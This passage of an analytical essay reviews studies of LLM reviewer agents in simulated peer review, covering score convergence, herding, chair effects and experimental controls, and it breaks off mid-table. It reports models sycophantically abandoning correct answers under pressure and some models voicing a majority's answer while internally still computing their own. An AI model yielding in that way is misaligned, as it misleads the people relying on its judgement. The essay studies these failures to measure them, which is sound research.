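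Jin and colleagues say that convergence is particularly evident when a highly knowledgeable or responsible reviewer dominates the discussion. Their figures don't support this well, because ratings converged most in the panel with an unknowledgeable reviewer. That reviewer probably started with a lower rating than the other two and then moved up towards them.

### The effect of careless and malicious reviewers

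Jin and colleagues also replaced one or two normal reviewers with irresponsible or malicious ones and recorded how the remaining normal reviewers' scores changed.

| Panel | Normal reviewers' average, before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Three normal | 5.053 → 5.110 | +0.06 |
| Two normal, one irresponsible | 5.056 → 5.015 | −0.04 |
| One normal, two irresponsible | 5.256 → 5.005 | −0.25 |
| Two normal, one malicious | 5.066 → 4.925 | −0.14 |
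| One normal, two malicious | 5.210 → 5.111 | −0.10 |

Jin and colleagues write in their introduction that biased reviewers caused a 0.25-point drop among unbiased ones. That number matches the figure for the panel with two irresponsible reviewers, who are careless but not biased. For malicious reviewers, the text and the table both give drops of 0.14 and 0.10.

Even these drops may overstate how much bad reviewers influence the others. When only one normal reviewer was left, its average started about 0.2 points above the baseline average, even before it saw the other reviews. On the panel with two malicious reviewers, it finished at 5.111, compared with the baseline's final average of 5.110. Its score may have fallen mainly because it started unusually high. The panel with one malicious reviewer is better evidence of influence, because its normal reviewers started close to the baseline.

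When three malicious reviewers worked together, their average score fell from 3.529 to 3.357. Jin and colleagues describe this as an echo chamber, in which reviewers with the same bias reinforce each other. But each reviewer was also given its instruction to be harsh again when it revised its score, so it may have lowered the score even on its own. Telling these explanations apart would require a malicious reviewer that reads the rebuttal and revises its score without seeing the other reviews.

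### Averaging is enough to produce convergence

Scores can converge even if nobody learns anything about the paper. Suppose three reviewers give it 3, 6 and 6. Each then calculates a new score, giving a weight of 0.7 to their own score and 0.15 to each colleague's. The new scores are

$$0.7 \times 3 + 0.15 \times (6 + 6) = 3.9, \qquad 0.7 \times 6 + 0.15 \times (3 + 6) = 5.55,$$

and 5.55 again for the third reviewer. The mean is still 5, but the spread has fallen by 45%.

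The same happens with any three scores. If each reviewer gives weight $w$ to their own score $x_i$ and splits the rest equally between the other two, and $m$ is the mean of the three, then

$$x_i' - m = \frac{3w-1}{2}\,(x_i - m).$$

Every reviewer's distance from the mean is multiplied by the same factor, which is 0.55 when $w = 0.7$. A weight of about 0.82 on one's own score would reproduce AgentReview's 27.2% fall. This is a small adjustment towards two colleagues' scores, so the fall doesn't require strong pressure to conform.

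Averaging can be rational for a reviewer, because if the reviewers' errors are independent, each colleague's score contains some information, and taking it into account will usually bring the reviewer closer to the truth. But it doesn't help the chair, who could already calculate the mean of 5 from the original scores, and it may hide useful information. Scores of 3, 6 and 6 suggest that one reviewer may have found a serious flaw, while 3.9, 5.55 and 5.55 look more like a mild disagreement about a mediocre paper. If the flaw is real, a good discussion should lower the two high scores towards 3.

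This simple model doesn't fit some of AgentReview's results. With a weight of 0.15 on each colleague, it predicts that a malicious reviewer who starts 1.94 points below two normal ones will rise by 0.58 points, while each normal reviewer will fall by 0.29. In AgentReview, the normal reviewers moved further than the malicious one (they fell by 0.20 points and it rose by 0.07, relative to the baseline), presumably because the malicious reviewer's prompt kept it harsh. The model also can't explain why the average score of three malicious reviewers fell, because averaging with equal weights leaves the mean unchanged.

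### Several rounds of discussion

In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) followed simulated reviewers over several rounds, using 1,950 papers submitted to ICLR 2025 and a procedure adapted from ReviewerToo. In each round, a pragmatist, a theorist and an empiricist scored the paper from 1 to 10. A chair agent summarised the discussion, an author agent replied, and the reviewers received the result before scoring the paper again.

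Ganesh and colleagues measured three trends:

- *Conformity* is a fall in the variance of the reviewers' scores from one round to the next.
- *Polarization* is a move of their mean score towards the nearer end of the scale.
- *Inertia* means that the mean changes less from each round to the next.

They found all three in peer review, as well as in agents that write code and agents that screen job applicants. Averaging would produce conformity. With the weights in the example above, three rounds would reduce the spread to 55%, 30% and then 17% of its original size. But averaging can't produce polarization, since it doesn't change the mean. The polarization may come from the author agent. If the mean is already in the upper half of the scale and rebuttals tend to raise scores, as they did in ReviewerToo, the mean will move towards 10 even if the reviewers don't influence each other.

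The differences between research areas also grew from round to round, so the system increasingly favoured papers on some subjects over others. Ganesh and colleagues interpret this as an uneven standard, in which small initial preferences grow stronger as the agents interact, though it would be reasonable if the discussion had revealed real differences in quality. A study that reports only how well the reviewers agree would miss this pattern, because reviewers can agree on every paper and still be unfair to an entire field.

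### Answers that change without any colleagues

To find out how much of this convergence comes from reading other reviews, we need to know how often reviewers would change their scores without seeing them. Kargaran and colleagues could not determine this from ICLR's records, because they had no control group of reviewers who never saw the other reviews. Such a group is easy to create with model reviewers.

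Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, did this for multiple-choice questions. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test that covers many academic subjects. They disagreed on 1,048, 1,040 of which had complete data. Each copy then answered the disputed questions again under three conditions, starting from the same first answer each time.

| What the agent learned about the others | Answers changed | Individual accuracy on disputed questions | Majority-vote accuracy on all questions |
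|---|---|---|---|
| First answers, before any revision | – | 36.9% | 76.22% |
| Nothing | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.35% |
| Their answers | 46.9% | 44.5% | 77.18% |
| Their answers and reasoning | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.35% |

More than a third of the answers changed even though the agents learned nothing about each other. Anyone who compared only the first and last rows would have attributed all these changes to the discussion.

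Hao and colleagues then looked at the answers that had stayed the same when the agent reconsidered alone. When these agents saw the others' answers without any reasoning, 29.3% switched to one of them. This is close to herding as defined earlier, since the agents had no arguments to consider. Of the 960 switches, 349 corrected a wrong answer, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

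When agents also saw each other's reasoning, their individual accuracy rose a little further, but the majority vote was no more accurate than when they reconsidered alone. On 107 questions the vote was right only when agents exchanged reasoning, and on another 107 it was right only when they reconsidered alone. An agent that joins a correct majority improves its own accuracy but doesn't change the outcome of the vote. Reviewers in a simulation could likewise each become slightly better judges during the discussion without improving the decision. Exchanging full reasoning also used 57% more tokens than reconsidering alone.

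An agent can only benefit from its colleagues if at least one of them is right. Among the agents that started with a wrong answer and kept it when they reconsidered alone, 49% had no colleague with the right answer. This is probably common in simulated review, where several copies of one model may all miss the same flaw.

The wording of a request also affects how often a model changes its answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers after a neutral request to answer again and 16.7% after an explicit request to reconsider. AgentReview's chair asks reviewers to reconsider their scores, so that request alone may cause some of the score changes.

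These percentages won't carry over directly to paper scores. A reviewer can move from a 5 to a 6 without either score being wrong. The rate of unprompted change also differs greatly between models. On the MMLU-Pro questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers without learning anything about the others, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Researchers simulating review would need to measure this rate for their own reviewer model. They could have each reviewer score the paper again alone, then after seeing only the others' scores, and then after reading the others' full reviews.

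Discouraging conformity in general may not help. Hao and colleagues used a prompt to encourage independent judgement in the fifth of agents most likely to follow the others. The prompt reduced harmful switches but also seemed to reduce helpful ones, and accuracy didn't measurably improve.

### More agreement without better answers

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, found that discussion can also make answers worse. They formed teams of ten agents, all copies of the same small model, and had them answer difficult mathematics problems and academic multiple-choice questions over three rounds. In one condition, each agent read the other nine agents' answers and reasoning between rounds. In another, each agent revised its answer alone. Agreement here means the share of agents that gave the team's most common answer.

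| Task and model | Agreement, alone → with discussion | Team accuracy, alone → with discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B | 73.0% → 83.5% | 61.0% → 58.8% |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.5% → 67.6% | 41.0% → 39.3% |
| Mathematics, Ministral 3 8B | 55.2% → 42.3% | 48.3% → 20.7% |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5 7B | 81.7% → 90.1% | 66.7% → 60.7% |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 64.0% → 79.6% | 47.7% → 45.0% |
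| Multiple choice, Ministral 3 8B | 84.1% → 83.5% | 65.3% → 62.0% |

Qwen and Llama agreed more after a discussion but were no more accurate. The differences in accuracy for Llama were not statistically significant. On the mathematics problems, Ministral often abandoned correct answers after reading other solutions but did not settle on a common one. Discussion used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as revising alone.

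A third condition gave the agents reasoning about unrelated problems. On the mathematics problems, Qwen did better with this material (63.2%) than with other agents' work on the actual problem (58.8%). The unrelated solutions may have contained useful arithmetic, but the result gives little reason to think that Qwen's agents benefited from checking each other's arguments.

Strong conformity doesn't seem to require a large team. When Qwen's agents saw only two colleagues, as a reviewer in AgentReview does, they adopted the most common answer from the previous round 69.4% of the time on the mathematics problems, compared with 73.4% when they saw nine. However, all three models are small, and the teams had no assigned roles or chair. Bertalanič and Fortuna limit their conclusions to this kind of team, so the experiment gives reason to worry about conformity in simulated review but doesn't measure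 it there.

An agent that changes its answer may also still internally represent the reason for its original answer. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) tested this with factual questions that require an unstated intermediate step. For example, a model has to identify Spain before it can name Madrid as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. After the model answered correctly, three scripted agents all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answered again. The smallest Qwen model switched to the wrong answer 8% of the time, Gemma 25%, a larger Qwen model 39% and Llama 90%.

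Ni and Zou then examined the models' internal activity with a technique that shows which words a model is close to producing. They measured how much more often the original intermediate step, such as Spain, appeared among the 100 strongest candidates than an unrelated control word did. When models gave in to the majority, the gap was 85 percentage points in the smallest Qwen model, 22 in the larger one and 24 in Gemma, but only 3 in Llama. These models were giving the majority's answer while still computing part of their own. A unanimous panel can therefore make models seem to agree more than they do internally, although this result doesn't show that they believed their original answer.

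Hiding a model's earlier answer also had a large effect. When Ni and Zou hid the smallest Qwen model's first answer, it gave in 89% of the time instead of 8%. Llama gave in less often when its answer was hidden, 71% of the time instead of 90%. The amount of convergence measured in a simulated review could therefore depend on whether a reviewer's first review stays in its context during the discussion.

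The discussion may also affect the chair agent. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had language models rate the same answers to factual questions with and without seeing what other agents had said about the question. Seeing those comments changed the ratings, in different directions for different models. The opinions in a discussion may similarly change a chair agent's rating of a paper, even if the agent learns no new facts about the paper.

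### Who speaks first

If early opinions carry too much weight, the order in which reviewers speak could affect the decision. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of effect with song recommendations. Agents running on one of 13 models chose four songs from a list of 48, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Hashemi and colleagues compared runs in which agents could see how many earlier agents had recommended each song with runs in which they could not.

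Seeing the counts moved the recommendations away from the agents' independent choices. For all 13 models, when the list also put the most popular songs first, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did. On average, the counts distorted the models' choices about four times as much as counts had distorted people's choices in a 2006 experiment with a similar ranked list. When the list was in random order, the distortion was about nine times as large.

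People also tended to recover from an early mistake. In 15 of the 16 human groups, popularity matched the songs' independent appeal better in the second half of the experiment than in the first. The models showed no consistent improvement. But more capable models generally herded less, and GPT-5 was close to the human level with the ranked list. The comparison is rough, because people listened to real songs and downloaded them, while the models read titles and lyrics. A panel of three reviewers is too small for a long chain of imitation, but a chair who always calls on the same reviewer first might still create a bias.

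The best evidence about human reviewers comes from a trial at ICML 2020. Stelmakh and colleagues selected 1,544 borderline papers whose reviewers disagreed in their initial scores, and randomly split them into two groups. For 755 papers, they asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the most negative one to contribute. For the other 789, they reversed the order. Asking both reviewers in each group kept the participants similar, so the groups differed mainly in who spoke first. Neither the reviewers nor the area chairs knew about the experiment.

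The requests worked reasonably well. The most positive reviewer opened 53% of discussions in the first group and 9% in the second, while the most negative reviewer opened 15% and 59%. If reviewers had followed whoever spoke first, the first group should have had a higher acceptance rate. ICML accepted 21% of papers in the first group and 25% in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.122). The 95% confidence interval for the first group's rate relative to the second's runs from 8 percentage points lower to 1 point higher, so a positive opening is unlikely to have raised the acceptance rate by much.

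The spread of scores within papers still fell by about a fifth in both groups, from around 1.1 on the six-point scale. Reviewers who opened the discussion moved towards the average of the initial scores, and the other reviewers' changes offset theirs, so the mean score barely changed. This resembles the averaging model. Some of the fall may have happened without discussion, because Stelmakh and colleagues had chosen papers with unusually large disagreements, which a second look would probably reduce.

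The trial tested only whether reviewers follow the first speaker. They could still herd towards the majority, whoever speaks first, and Stelmakh and colleagues cite another randomised study by Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019) that found a strong effect of social influence on experts' evaluations. The ICML trial would be easy to repeat with reviewer agents, because they always do what the chair asks. A difference in acceptance rates would be evidence that the agents give more weight to the first speaker than people do.

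Convergence among human reviewers' scores can also mislead researchers who study final scores. *The Review Lottery* (2026) uses post-discussion ICLR scores to estimate how often two separate committees would agree about a paper. Its statistical model treats agreement reached in discussion as evidence of the paper's quality, so it overestimates how consistent the committees would be. In 2020, for example, all reviewers gave the same final score to 23.7% of papers, while the statistical model predicted 19.2%. Reviewer agents whose scores converge would cause the same problem if researchers treated their final scores as independent.

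### Reviews that are alike before the discussion

Model reviewers start with less to disagree about. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026), an ICML position paper, compared human and AI reviews of 60 ICLR 2026 submissions. The AI reviewers, which ran on GPT-5.1 and Claude, did not discuss the papers. Baumann and colleagues converted each review into a vector that represents its content and style, then measured the similarity between reviews of the same paper. On a scale with a maximum of 1, the average similarity was 0.811 for human reviews and 0.882 for AI reviews. The difference was even clearer in the sections on weaknesses and questions, so similar summaries don't fully explain it.

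AI reviews of different papers were also more alike than human ones. Their average similarity was 0.646 for GPT-5.1 and 0.553 for Claude, compared with 0.470 for human reviews. The AI reviewers often asked questions that would fit almost any paper. One of Claude's stock phrases appeared in reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in fewer than 1%.

AI reviewers' scores also correlated more strongly with each other (0.49) than with human scores (0.15). Human scores are noisy, which lowers any correlation with them, but the difference suggests that AI reviewers share preferences that human reviewers don't.

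*Discuss More, Comment Less* (2026) has its review agents write their first comments independently to reduce conformity. This prevents them from copying each other, but they can still make the same mistakes separately, so protecting reviewers from each other's influence has limited benefit. Ganesh and colleagues found that mixed panels had the same problems as panels with a single model, because models from different families often have the same blind spots.

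## Telling persuasion from capitulation

The average score shift after a rebuttal combines justified corrections, capitulation, and changes that would have happened without any reply. To separate them, an experimenter has to know before the author replies which criticisms are right.

### Progressive and regressive changes

In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) drew a similar distinction for questions with known answers. They asked three models 500 algebra questions and 500 medical questions, then contradicted every answer, right or wrong. They called a change from wrong to right progressive sycophancy and a change from right to wrong regressive sycophancy. Of 15,345 usable replies, 58.19% counted as sycophantic (43.52% progressive and 14.66% regressive). The models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024.

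The objections had four levels of strength. The weakest only contradicted the model. The second added a claim of expertise, the third also gave a justification, and the strongest also included an invented citation with an abstract. Objections with invented citations produced the most regressive changes (from a right answer to a wrong one) and the fewest progressive changes (from wrong to right).

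"Sycophancy" is a misleading name for many of these changes, since a model that corrects its algebra after reading a justification has done what it should. Fanous and colleagues also didn't test whether the model would change its answer if asked again without an objection. Hao and colleagues found that 37% of disputed answers changed under that condition. Finally, both percentages are shares of all replies, so they depend on how often the model was right at first, since a model with few right answers can't change many of them to wrong ones.

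Newer models seem to change their answers much less. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure on 400 questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, using the strongest objection. GPT-4o, the grader in the original study, classified 23.2% of the replies as sycophantic. Gemini 3.8 Flash classified 10.0% of the same replies as sycophantic, with 21 changes from wrong to right and 19 from right to wrong. The comparison with 58.19% is rough, because that figure pools all four strengths of objection. Yang and colleagues found that small open models still do badly on a version of this test.

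Of the 40 exchanges that Gemini had flagged, Pulipaka and colleagues read the 20 that their own judge had rated harmless. Nine were valid corrections. In the other 11, the model had kept a correct answer and Gemini had wrongly marked it as incorrect. Seven of those 11 replies opened with a small concession before rejecting the objection. Reviewers do this too, for instance when they thank the author for a clarification but keep their main criticism. A grader deciding whether a reviewer agent withdrew a criticism should therefore read the whole exchange, and people should check a sample of its decisions.

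### Four conditions

In peer review, the experimenter has to control both the criticism and the reply. Suppose a psychology paper explains how its authors calculated their main measure, but a reviewer wrongly complains that the explanation is missing. The author correctly replies that it is in the methods section. If the experimenter deletes the explanation from the paper, the criticism becomes valid and the reply becomes false, though the wording of both stays the same. A reviewer agent can therefore only tell the two cases apart by checking the paper.

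The full experiment has four conditions:

| Condition | Criticism | What the reviewer agent receives | What a good reviewer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | Valid or mistaken | A request to score the paper again | Changes its review only if it finds a mistake itself |
| Reply without evidence | Valid or mistaken | A confident denial, with no reasons | The same as with no reply |
| Sound reply | Mistaken | A reply that shows the mistake | Withdraws the criticism |
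| Unsound reply | Valid | A reply that looks equally good but is wrong | Keeps the criticism |

The no-reply condition measures how much scores change when a reviewer scores the paper again without a reply. Comparing these changes with those after a reply that offers no evidence gives the effect of contradiction alone. *When AI reviews science* reports that replies without evidence raised scores, but it compares the new scores with the first ones, so some of the rise could come from scoring the paper twice.

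The sound-rebuttal and empty-denial conditions should both include valid and mistaken criticisms. If an agent withdraws more mistaken criticisms than valid ones even after an empty denial, it could already partly distinguish the weak criticisms, so the difference after a sound rebuttal shouldn't be attributed entirely to the rebuttal.

Replies that point to a passage test only whether the agent checks the text. To test its reasoning, the experimenter could pair a correct derivation with one that contains an error. New experimental results are harder to include, because the agent can't check them.

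Small differences in wording can spoil the comparison. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) examined SycEval's finding that models yield more often when an objection comes before their answer than when it comes after. At the two weakest levels of objection, only the early version named an alternative answer. When the late version named one too, models adopted that answer 14 to 49 percentage points more often, depending on the model and type of question. With this difference removed, the effect of timing reversed in three of five tests. A rebuttal that asks for a 6 may likewise have more effect than an equally good one that names no score, so either all or none of the replies in the experiment should name a score.

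The position of the instructions also matters. When Gupta and colleagues moved an instruction about the answer's format from the objection to the question and slightly changed its wording, one small model gave way 19.0 points more often and another 7.8 points less often. The request for a new score should therefore keep the same wording and position in all four conditions. Gupta and colleagues also sampled 20 answers per question, because a model that gives way in a fifth of its samples can appear never to give way if the experimenter looks only at its most likely answer.

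### Measuring the difference

Let $S_c$ be the average score shift in condition $c$. The shift beyond the no-reply condition is

$$E_c = S_c - S_{\text{no reply}}.$$

This removes changes that would have happened without a rebuttal, but it doesn't show whether the remaining changes were justified. For that, let $W_m$ be the share of mistaken criticisms that the agent withdraws after a sound reply, and $W_v$ the share of valid criticisms that it withdraws after an unsound one. The difference is

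$$D = W_m - W_v.$$

A perfect reviewer has $D = 1$. A reviewer that is equally likely to withdraw valid and mistaken criticisms has $D = 0$, and one that is more likely to withdraw valid criticisms has a negative $D$.

In this invented example, two reviewer agents each write 200 reviews, and each review has one disputed criticism. Half the criticisms are mistaken and get sound replies, and half are valid and get unsound replies. Withdrawing a criticism raises the score by one point, and nothing else changes it.

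| Invented example | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken criticisms withdrawn ($W_m$) | 70 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Valid criticisms withdrawn ($W_v$) | 10 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Average shift with replies | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Average shift with no reply | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Shift beyond no reply | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Difference ($D$) | 0.60 | 0 |

Reviewer A and Reviewer B have the same average shift, with or without the correction for the no-reply condition. But Reviewer A usually recognises a sound reply, while Reviewer B withdraws 40% of its criticisms regardless of what the author writes.

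The experimenter should report both shares alongside $D$, because an agent that withdraws 90% of mistaken criticisms and 60% of valid ones has the same $D$ as one that withdraws 30% of mistaken criticisms and no valid ones. If the agent withdraws more mistaken criticisms than valid ones in the no-reply condition, the experimenter should also subtract that gap from $D$ to measure the effect of the replies.

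Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested four small models on general knowledge, fact-checking and mathematics questions. They measured how often each model corrected a wrong answer after reading a reference note, and how often it gave up a right answer when a user suggested a wrong one without evidence. The shares were 53.7% and 17.1% for Qwen3-8B, and 60.7% and 70.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, so an unsupported suggestion changed the Llama model's answers more often than evidence did. The two shares aren't strictly comparable, because the questions a model gets wrong are probably harder, and some notes may not have settled them.

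All four models corrected fewer answers when the user presented the same note as their own opinion, and Qwen3-8B's share fell to 40.0%. Reviewer agents might likewise discount sound rebuttals because they come from the author, who wants the paper accepted. Some caution towards authors is sensible, but not about statements that the agent can check in the paper.

### Why a reviewer shouldn't simply stand firm

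A reviewer agent that ignored every rebuttal would never capitulate, but it would also never correct a mistake, so its $D$ would be 0, like Reviewer B's. How much this matters depends on the share of its criticisms that are valid. If half are valid, as in the invented example, Reviewer A ends up right on 160 of the 200 criticisms, while Reviewer B and the reviewer that ignores rebuttals are each right on 100. If four in five are valid, Reviewer A is right on 86%, the reviewer that ignores rebuttals on 80% and Reviewer B on 56%. Ignoring rebuttals is then much better than handling them as Reviewer B does, but it is better than handling them as Reviewer A does only if more than 87.5% of the criticisms are valid.

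Training a model to keep its answers under pressure can also make it ignore evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues trained models to keep right answers when challenged. On fact-checking questions, the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B gave up right answers fell by 32.9 percentage points, but the rate at which it corrected wrong answers after reading evidence also fell, by about 50 points. Three of the four models had this trade-off on three of the four data sets. With Qwen3-8B, the training didn't reduce how often it gave in at all. Training models both to keep right answers and to correct wrong ones helped, though every model still had the problem on at least one data set.

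Results with larger models are more encouraging. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight current models in conversations about everyday subjects such as work and family, in which a simulated user kept pressing a point. An instruction to put accuracy first cut the share of conversations with sycophancy from 27.4% to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra, and the drop in percentage points was larger for the other seven. The judge never found a model refusing to change its view after valid new evidence, with or without the instruction. That evidence may have been easier to recognise than a good argument in a technical rebuttal. Still, it seems possible for models to resist pressure without ignoring valid evidence, and a similar instruction would be easy to test on reviewer agents. The main drawback was that most models became colder towards the user, which matters less in a review.

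### Expert labels

ReviewCritique, a data set of reviews of 100 papers on language processing, is one source of criticisms that have already been judged valid or invalid. Du, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers*, had two experts independently judge each sentence of the reviews, and a senior expert settled disagreements. Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *DIAGPaper*, count 1,374 valid and 364 invalid segments in the data set (about 79% valid). Du and colleagues report larger totals for the human reviews, with 713 "deficient" sentences out of 11,376. The smaller counts probably cover only criticisms, not summaries or praise.

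The label "deficient" covers criticism that is offensive, unhelpful or unsupported, as well as criticism that is mistaken. A reviewer who writes that a paper misses related work, without naming any, may well be right, and then no honest reply can show otherwise. Sentences in which the reviewer misunderstood the paper or overlooked something in it are more useful. They make up 42.5% of the deficient sentences written by humans, or about 300. The experts explained what was wrong with each one, which gives an experimenter material for a sound reply.

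The experts read the authors' rebuttals before labelling. Du and colleagues did not infer the labels from the rebuttals alone, because authors sometimes overstate their results or give in to unfair criticism to please a reviewer. But a persuasive rebuttal could still have influenced an expert, and reviewer agents that wrongly accept the same argument would then score better. The papers date from 2020 to 2023 and their reviews are public, so the discussions may also be in newer models' training data.

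People wrote most of the labelled reviews, and a reviewer agent may not defend another reviewer's criticism as it would its own. The data set also includes 60 reviews by older models, which contain 225 deficient sentences, but only about 35 of these involve a misunderstanding or an oversight. The models' most common fault was asking for work beyond the paper's scope.

### Planted errors

Experimenters can also create flaws themselves. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing text and others by deleting it. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71, and the worst, a commercial reviewing tool, found 30. Together, the systems found 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. Planted errors are especially useful for a rebuttal experiment because the unaltered paper provides a matching case in which the same criticism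 is mistaken.

Planted errors may differ from those researchers actually make, and Litvak points out that nobody knows how common each kind of real error is. The original papers also have flaws that nobody has catalogued, so if a reviewer agent criticises something other than the planted error, the experimenter doesn't know whether the criticism is valid. Litvak could therefore count missed errors but not false alarms.

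Reviewer agents also often miss the planted error, and an agent can't withdraw a criticism it never made. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports a test in which AgentReview's procedure found the error in 15% of 115 papers and the best system found it in 27%. In *FLAWS* (2025), GPT-5 identified 39.1% of errors that invalidated a paper's claims, even with ten guesses per paper. The experimenter can avoid this problem by writing the criticism into the agent's initial review. But Kumaran and colleagues found that having chosen an answer makes a model less likely to change it, so an agent might give up an inserted criticism more easily than its own. Running the experiment with both kinds of criticism would show how large this effect is.

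### Controls in the published simulations

No published simulation seems to combine these controls. AgentReview has no labelled criticisms, and its run without rebuttals also leaves out the discussion, so it can't serve as a no-reply condition. *When AI reviews science* includes the reply without evidence but none of the other three conditions. Li, Li and colleagues came closest to comparing sound and unsound replies by comparing real rebuttals with damaged versions. But they didn't establish which criticisms were valid, and their model acted as the area chair rather than a reviewer.

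ReviewerToo allows a cruder check, because Sahu and colleagues compared its recommendations with ICLR's decisions. After rebuttal, its reviewers became more lenient towards rejected papers than towards accepted ones, so the change for accepted papers minus the change for rejected papers would be negative. However, the rejected papers also had more room to rise. Some of the change may also be unrelated to the rebuttal. Sahu and colleagues could measure how much with only one more model call per review, asking the reviewer for a second recommendation without showing it the author's reply.

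## How scores become decisions

A higher score after a rebuttal helps an author only if it changes the decision. AgentReview's chair agent accepts three or four papers from each batch of ten and doesn't have to choose the ones with the highest scores. In separate runs, Jin and colleagues changed the kind of chair, removed rebuttals, or removed scores, then compared the decisions with those in the baseline.

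### Chair styles and measures of agreement

The simplest way to compare two runs is to measure the share of papers that get the same decision in both. This share can be high even when the two sets of accepted papers have little in common, because the chair rejects most papers in each run. The published figures imply that the chair accepted about 30% of the papers each time. Two chairs who each picked 30% at random would both accept 9% of the papers and both reject 49%, so they would agree on 58%.

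Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance.

The Jaccard index $J$ leaves out the papers that both chairs reject. It is the number of papers that both accept, divided by the number that at least one accepts. If each accepts $n$ papers and $s$ of these are the same, then $J = s/(2n-s)$, so the shared fraction of accepted papers is

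$$\frac{s}{n} = \frac{2J}{1+J}.$$

The last column of the table uses this formula to show how many of the baseline's accepted papers lost their place.

| Change from the baseline | Agreement | Kappa | Jaccard index | Accepted papers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive chair | 82.41% | 0.578 | 0.542 | 30% |
| Conformist chair | 82.03% | 0.569 | 0.535 | 30% |
| Authoritarian chair | 69.41% | 0.266 | 0.319 | 52% |
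| No rebuttal and no discussion | 86.14% | 0.668 | 0.622 | 23% |
| No scores | 60.40% | 0.052 | 0.200 | 67% |
| Random choice of 30% (calculated) | 58% | 0 | 0.18 | 70% |

Jin and colleagues single out the inclusive chair, which combines the reviewers' opinions with its own, as closest to the baseline. It led the conformist chair, which mostly follows the reviewers, by only two papers out of 523. The authoritarian chair, whose prompt tells it to mostly ignore the reviewers, replaced about half of the accepted papers, while the other two chairs replaced only 30%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain that difference.

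Jin and colleagues also suggest that the authoritarian chair may accept weaker papers and reject stronger ones. Low agreement with the baseline can't show this, because the baseline's decisions may be wrong too. A chair that reads the paper itself might notice when the reviewers have given in to a bad rebuttal. Comparing each chair's decisions with ICLR's would be a fairer test.

### Removing the rebuttal

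In Jin and colleagues' simulation, removing the rebuttal changed nearly a quarter of the accepted papers, about 36 of 155. The same share of the 5,355 papers accepted at ICLR 2026 would be about 1,250. Jin and colleagues call the effect "surprisingly minimal", and the runs with and without the rebuttal did agree on 86.14% of decisions. However, their Jaccard index of 0.622 means that they shared only about 77% of their accepted papers.

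It isn't clear how much of this change is due to removing the rebuttal. To find out, Jin and colleagues would have needed to run the baseline a second time, and neither the article nor its appendix reports such a run. If a repeat also replaced 23% of the accepted papers, removing the rebuttal would have had no detectable effect, but if it replaced only 5%, removing the rebuttal would explain most of the change. Based on the average cost of their runs, a repeat would have cost about $150.

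In their other runs, making one reviewer benign replaced 23% of the accepted papers, while making one reviewer knowledgeable replaced 54%. Yet both panels' average scores stayed within 0.07 points of the baseline's. This large difference in outcomes despite similar scores suggests that chance, or some unreported difference in procedure, strongly affects these comparisons.

NeurIPS 2021 gave 882 papers to two independent committees, a kind of repeat run that AgentReview lacks. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23.0% of the papers, and that the other committee would have rejected about half of the papers that one accepted. Their agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.35. AgentReview's decisions look much more stable, but its two runs used the same initial reviews, whereas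 the NeurIPS committees had different reviewers and chairs.

Model reviewers may well be more consistent than people. In *APRES* (2026), running the same model twice and applying a threshold to its ratings produced more consistent decisions than two human committees did. But consistency depends on the model. *Style over Substance?* (2026) measured how much scores vary when a model reviews the same paper ten times. The standard deviation was about 0.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

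Even with a repeat run, the comparison would measure the combined effect of the rebuttal and the reviewers' discussion. The human data have the same limitation. In the NeurIPS experiment, the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before the rebuttal and discussion and 0.586 afterwards, so the two stages hardly increased agreement between the committees.

Jin and colleagues offer two explanations for the small effect they see. One is anchoring, although the author agent's lack of new results could explain the effect equally well. The design that Liu and colleagues used with people could test for anchoring in reviewer agents. One group would read the paper and a sound rebuttal together, while the other would score the paper before seeing the rebuttal. If the agents anchor, the second group's final scores would be lower.

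AgentReview's other explanation for the unchanged decisions is that all papers improve during the rebuttal, so their ranking stays the same. This would leave the decisions unchanged only because the simulation accepts a fixed share of papers.

### Quota and threshold rules

Suppose ten papers have the average scores in the second column below. A quota rule accepts the three highest-scoring papers, and a threshold rule accepts every paper that scores at least 6.

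| Paper | Before the rebuttal | All rise by 0.5 | Only D, F and H rise by 0.5 |
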